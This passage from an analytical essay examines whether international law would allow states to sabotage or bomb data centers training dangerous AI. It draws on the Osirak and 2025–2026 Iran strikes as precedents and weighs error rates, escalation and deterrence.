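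C has not breached a treaty it never joined, so A would need to find another breach. The most plausible candidate is a breach of the duty to prevent harm across borders. If that duty covers AI, and C let a company start a dangerous run without assessing the risks, A might freeze C's central bank reserves until C assessed them. The commission left open whether states that have suffered no special injury may do the same. A does not need a breach to refuse visas to C's officials, because it normally has no duty to let them in.

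Sabotage is harder to classify, partly because governments disagree about how the law applies to cyber operations:

| What A does | Likely legal position if C has attacked nobody |
|---|---|
| Spies on C's developers | No general international ban, but C can prosecute the spies |
| Secretly corrupts a training run | Probably violates C's sovereignty, unless A can justify it as a countermeasure |
| Destroys chips or a power plant with a cyberattack | Probably a use of force, because of the physical damage |
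| Bombs the data center | A use of force that would normally entitle C to defend itself |

Hendrycks and colleagues favour cyberattacks because some leave few signs and cause little diplomatic trouble. The same secrecy makes such attacks hard to justify as countermeasures, because C has no reason to change its policy if it thinks a software bug caused its training run to fail.

### Israel's attack on Osirak

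On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel said it had acted in self-defence because Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. It also argued that it could not wait, because bombing a working reactor would spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted in favour, but the Council imposed no sanctions.

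Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and had no nuclear weapon when the Gulf War began in 1991, so the attack's defenders consider it a success. But in 2011 the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the attack and started a secret one afterwards. Iraq switched to enriching uranium, and inspectors found out how far it had got only after the war. Israel's attack seems to have delayed one route to a bomb but made Iraq more determined to find another.

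### The attacks on Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States struck nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's declared enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A leaked American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, whereas the Pentagon later put it at about two years.

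The exception was a plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared only on 12 June. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started first. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. It has also been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, as Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

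The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nuclear facilities were also hit again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. President Trump said a major reason for the war was to keep Iran from developing a nuclear weapon, though he had insisted that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" its nuclear programme. By June the United States and Iran had reached a memorandum of understanding, but Trump said he might resume military action if he was not satisfied with its implementation (RFE/RL's *Trump Says US Could Start 'Dropping Bombs' If Iran Doesn't 'Behave'*).

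The bombing appears to have stopped work at the known sites. In October 2026 IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities (Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026)). But the agency now knows much less about the rest of the programme. Its inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant since June 2025. Iran says it remains bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Open Magazine's *Iran Calls US ‘Greatest Threat’ to Nuclear Non-Proliferation Over Strike Warnings* (2026)), but it refuses to discuss further inspections while the American president threatens new attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

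The fighting also spread. In March 2026 the European Union complained of Iranian attacks on several other countries in the region (*EU Statement on Agenda item 5d*, 2026). In May a drone carrying a large explosive charge damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant then needed backup diesel power, according to the IAEA (2026).

Governments disagreed about the law far more than they had in 1981. In 2025 the United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, and the G7 group of large democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Russia and China condemned the attacks, and Iran calls them "wars of aggression". Many international lawyers considered the 2025 strikes unlawful because no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent. The United States could have vetoed any Council resolution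 condemning the attacks.

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes as a precedent for Article XII. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, does too, and calls the American attack "limited". The second war makes the example less reassuring, because Article XII forbids regime change, yet a campaign that began with nuclear sites led within nine months to one that killed the head of state. Iran is also a party to the treaty it is accused of breaking, and the IAEA's board had found it in breach the day before the first attack. An AI developer outside the coalition would have broken no treaty, so the legal case against it would be weaker.

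A data center is much easier to destroy than a uranium plant inside a mountain, but its most dangerous product, a trained model, is easier to move than uranium because an engineer can copy it onto a few disks. The coalition would therefore have to attack before training ended, when it would have the least evidence of what the model could do.

### One dangerous project against the risk of war

The case for force rests on expected deaths. If a project has a 10 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll is 800 million, far more than any attack on a single data center would cause. If nothing else would stop the project, even an attack that killed many people could save lives overall. The calculation changes if the attack hits the wrong target, only postpones the project or starts a larger war.

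Mistakes would be likely if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that one in twenty suspicious data centers is training a superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies identify 90 percent of those but also wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 sites, they would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones. If all of them were attacked, about two in three attacks would hit a harmless site. Inspections could reduce errors, but a non-party need not allow them. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programs that turned out not to exist, even though UN inspectors had recently been working there.

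A target with nuclear weapons could respond catastrophically. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives this as one reason states might not attack a rival's data centers, since the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons. If the United States and China both joined the coalition, they would not need to bomb each other. But seven other countries also have nuclear weapons, and some might stay out. Article XII applies to them equally, but in practice members would be much quicker to attack a country that could not strike back, which would give other governments a reason to want nuclear weapons.

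The same work also doubts that leaders would attack over a technology that many of them regard as science fiction. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. It suggests that a leading AI power could make one less likely by showing rivals that it would not use its systems to dominate them. That might reassure a country that fears conquest, but it would not reassure one that expects the leading power to lose control of its AI.

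Attacks would also encourage developers to hide. After one bombing, the next government might build smaller sites, spread them out or put them underground. This would take time and money, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue. But if training methods keep improving, a hidden cluster too small to matter today could become dangerous within a few years. A government that expected an attack might also hurry and skip safety work, which would raise the risk of the accident that the coalition feared.

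### Whether fear alone could be enough

If Anyone Builds It argues that leaders who understood the danger would have no reason to reject a ban, because they would expect to die too. Even North Korea, which broke international rules to get nuclear weapons, has not used them. The book argues that people who expect countries to cheat are imagining something like a 95 percent chance of great wealth and a 5 percent chance that everyone dies, but that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would be suicide. Katzke and Futerman also think that racing is self-defeating for a state that believes in the danger.

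The argument depends on what leaders believe, and a government that accepted the 5 percent figure might well build. North Korea is also an awkward example because it was willing to build its weapons, whereas building superintelligence may itself be fatal. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that some leaders may not understand the danger. It proposes that the major powers warn those leaders that they would respond in self-defence, and use force if the warnings fail. Shared fear would therefore reduce the number of states the coalition had to threaten, perhaps to none, but the threat of force would remain.

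*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) questions whether fear would stop even states that share it. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a leader strikes first only if the gain from success exceeds

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it does not, and I is the upfront cost. With I = 10 and π = 0.5, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises V from 120 to 1,020, so a leader must stand to gain more before starting a war that would be more destructive.

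In the paper's model of an AI race, the prospect of a greater disaster does not deter a state in this way, because its rival builds AI whether or not the state waits, and the loser cannot strike back.

That conclusion assumes that the rival keeps going. If the coalition's members had stopped, a non-party that also held back would remove most of the remaining risk, and fear could restrain it, as *If Anyone Builds It* predicts. But the non-party would need to see enough of the coalition's inspection results to be sure that the members were not racing ahead in secret. MIRI's draft gives all of those results to the United States and China.
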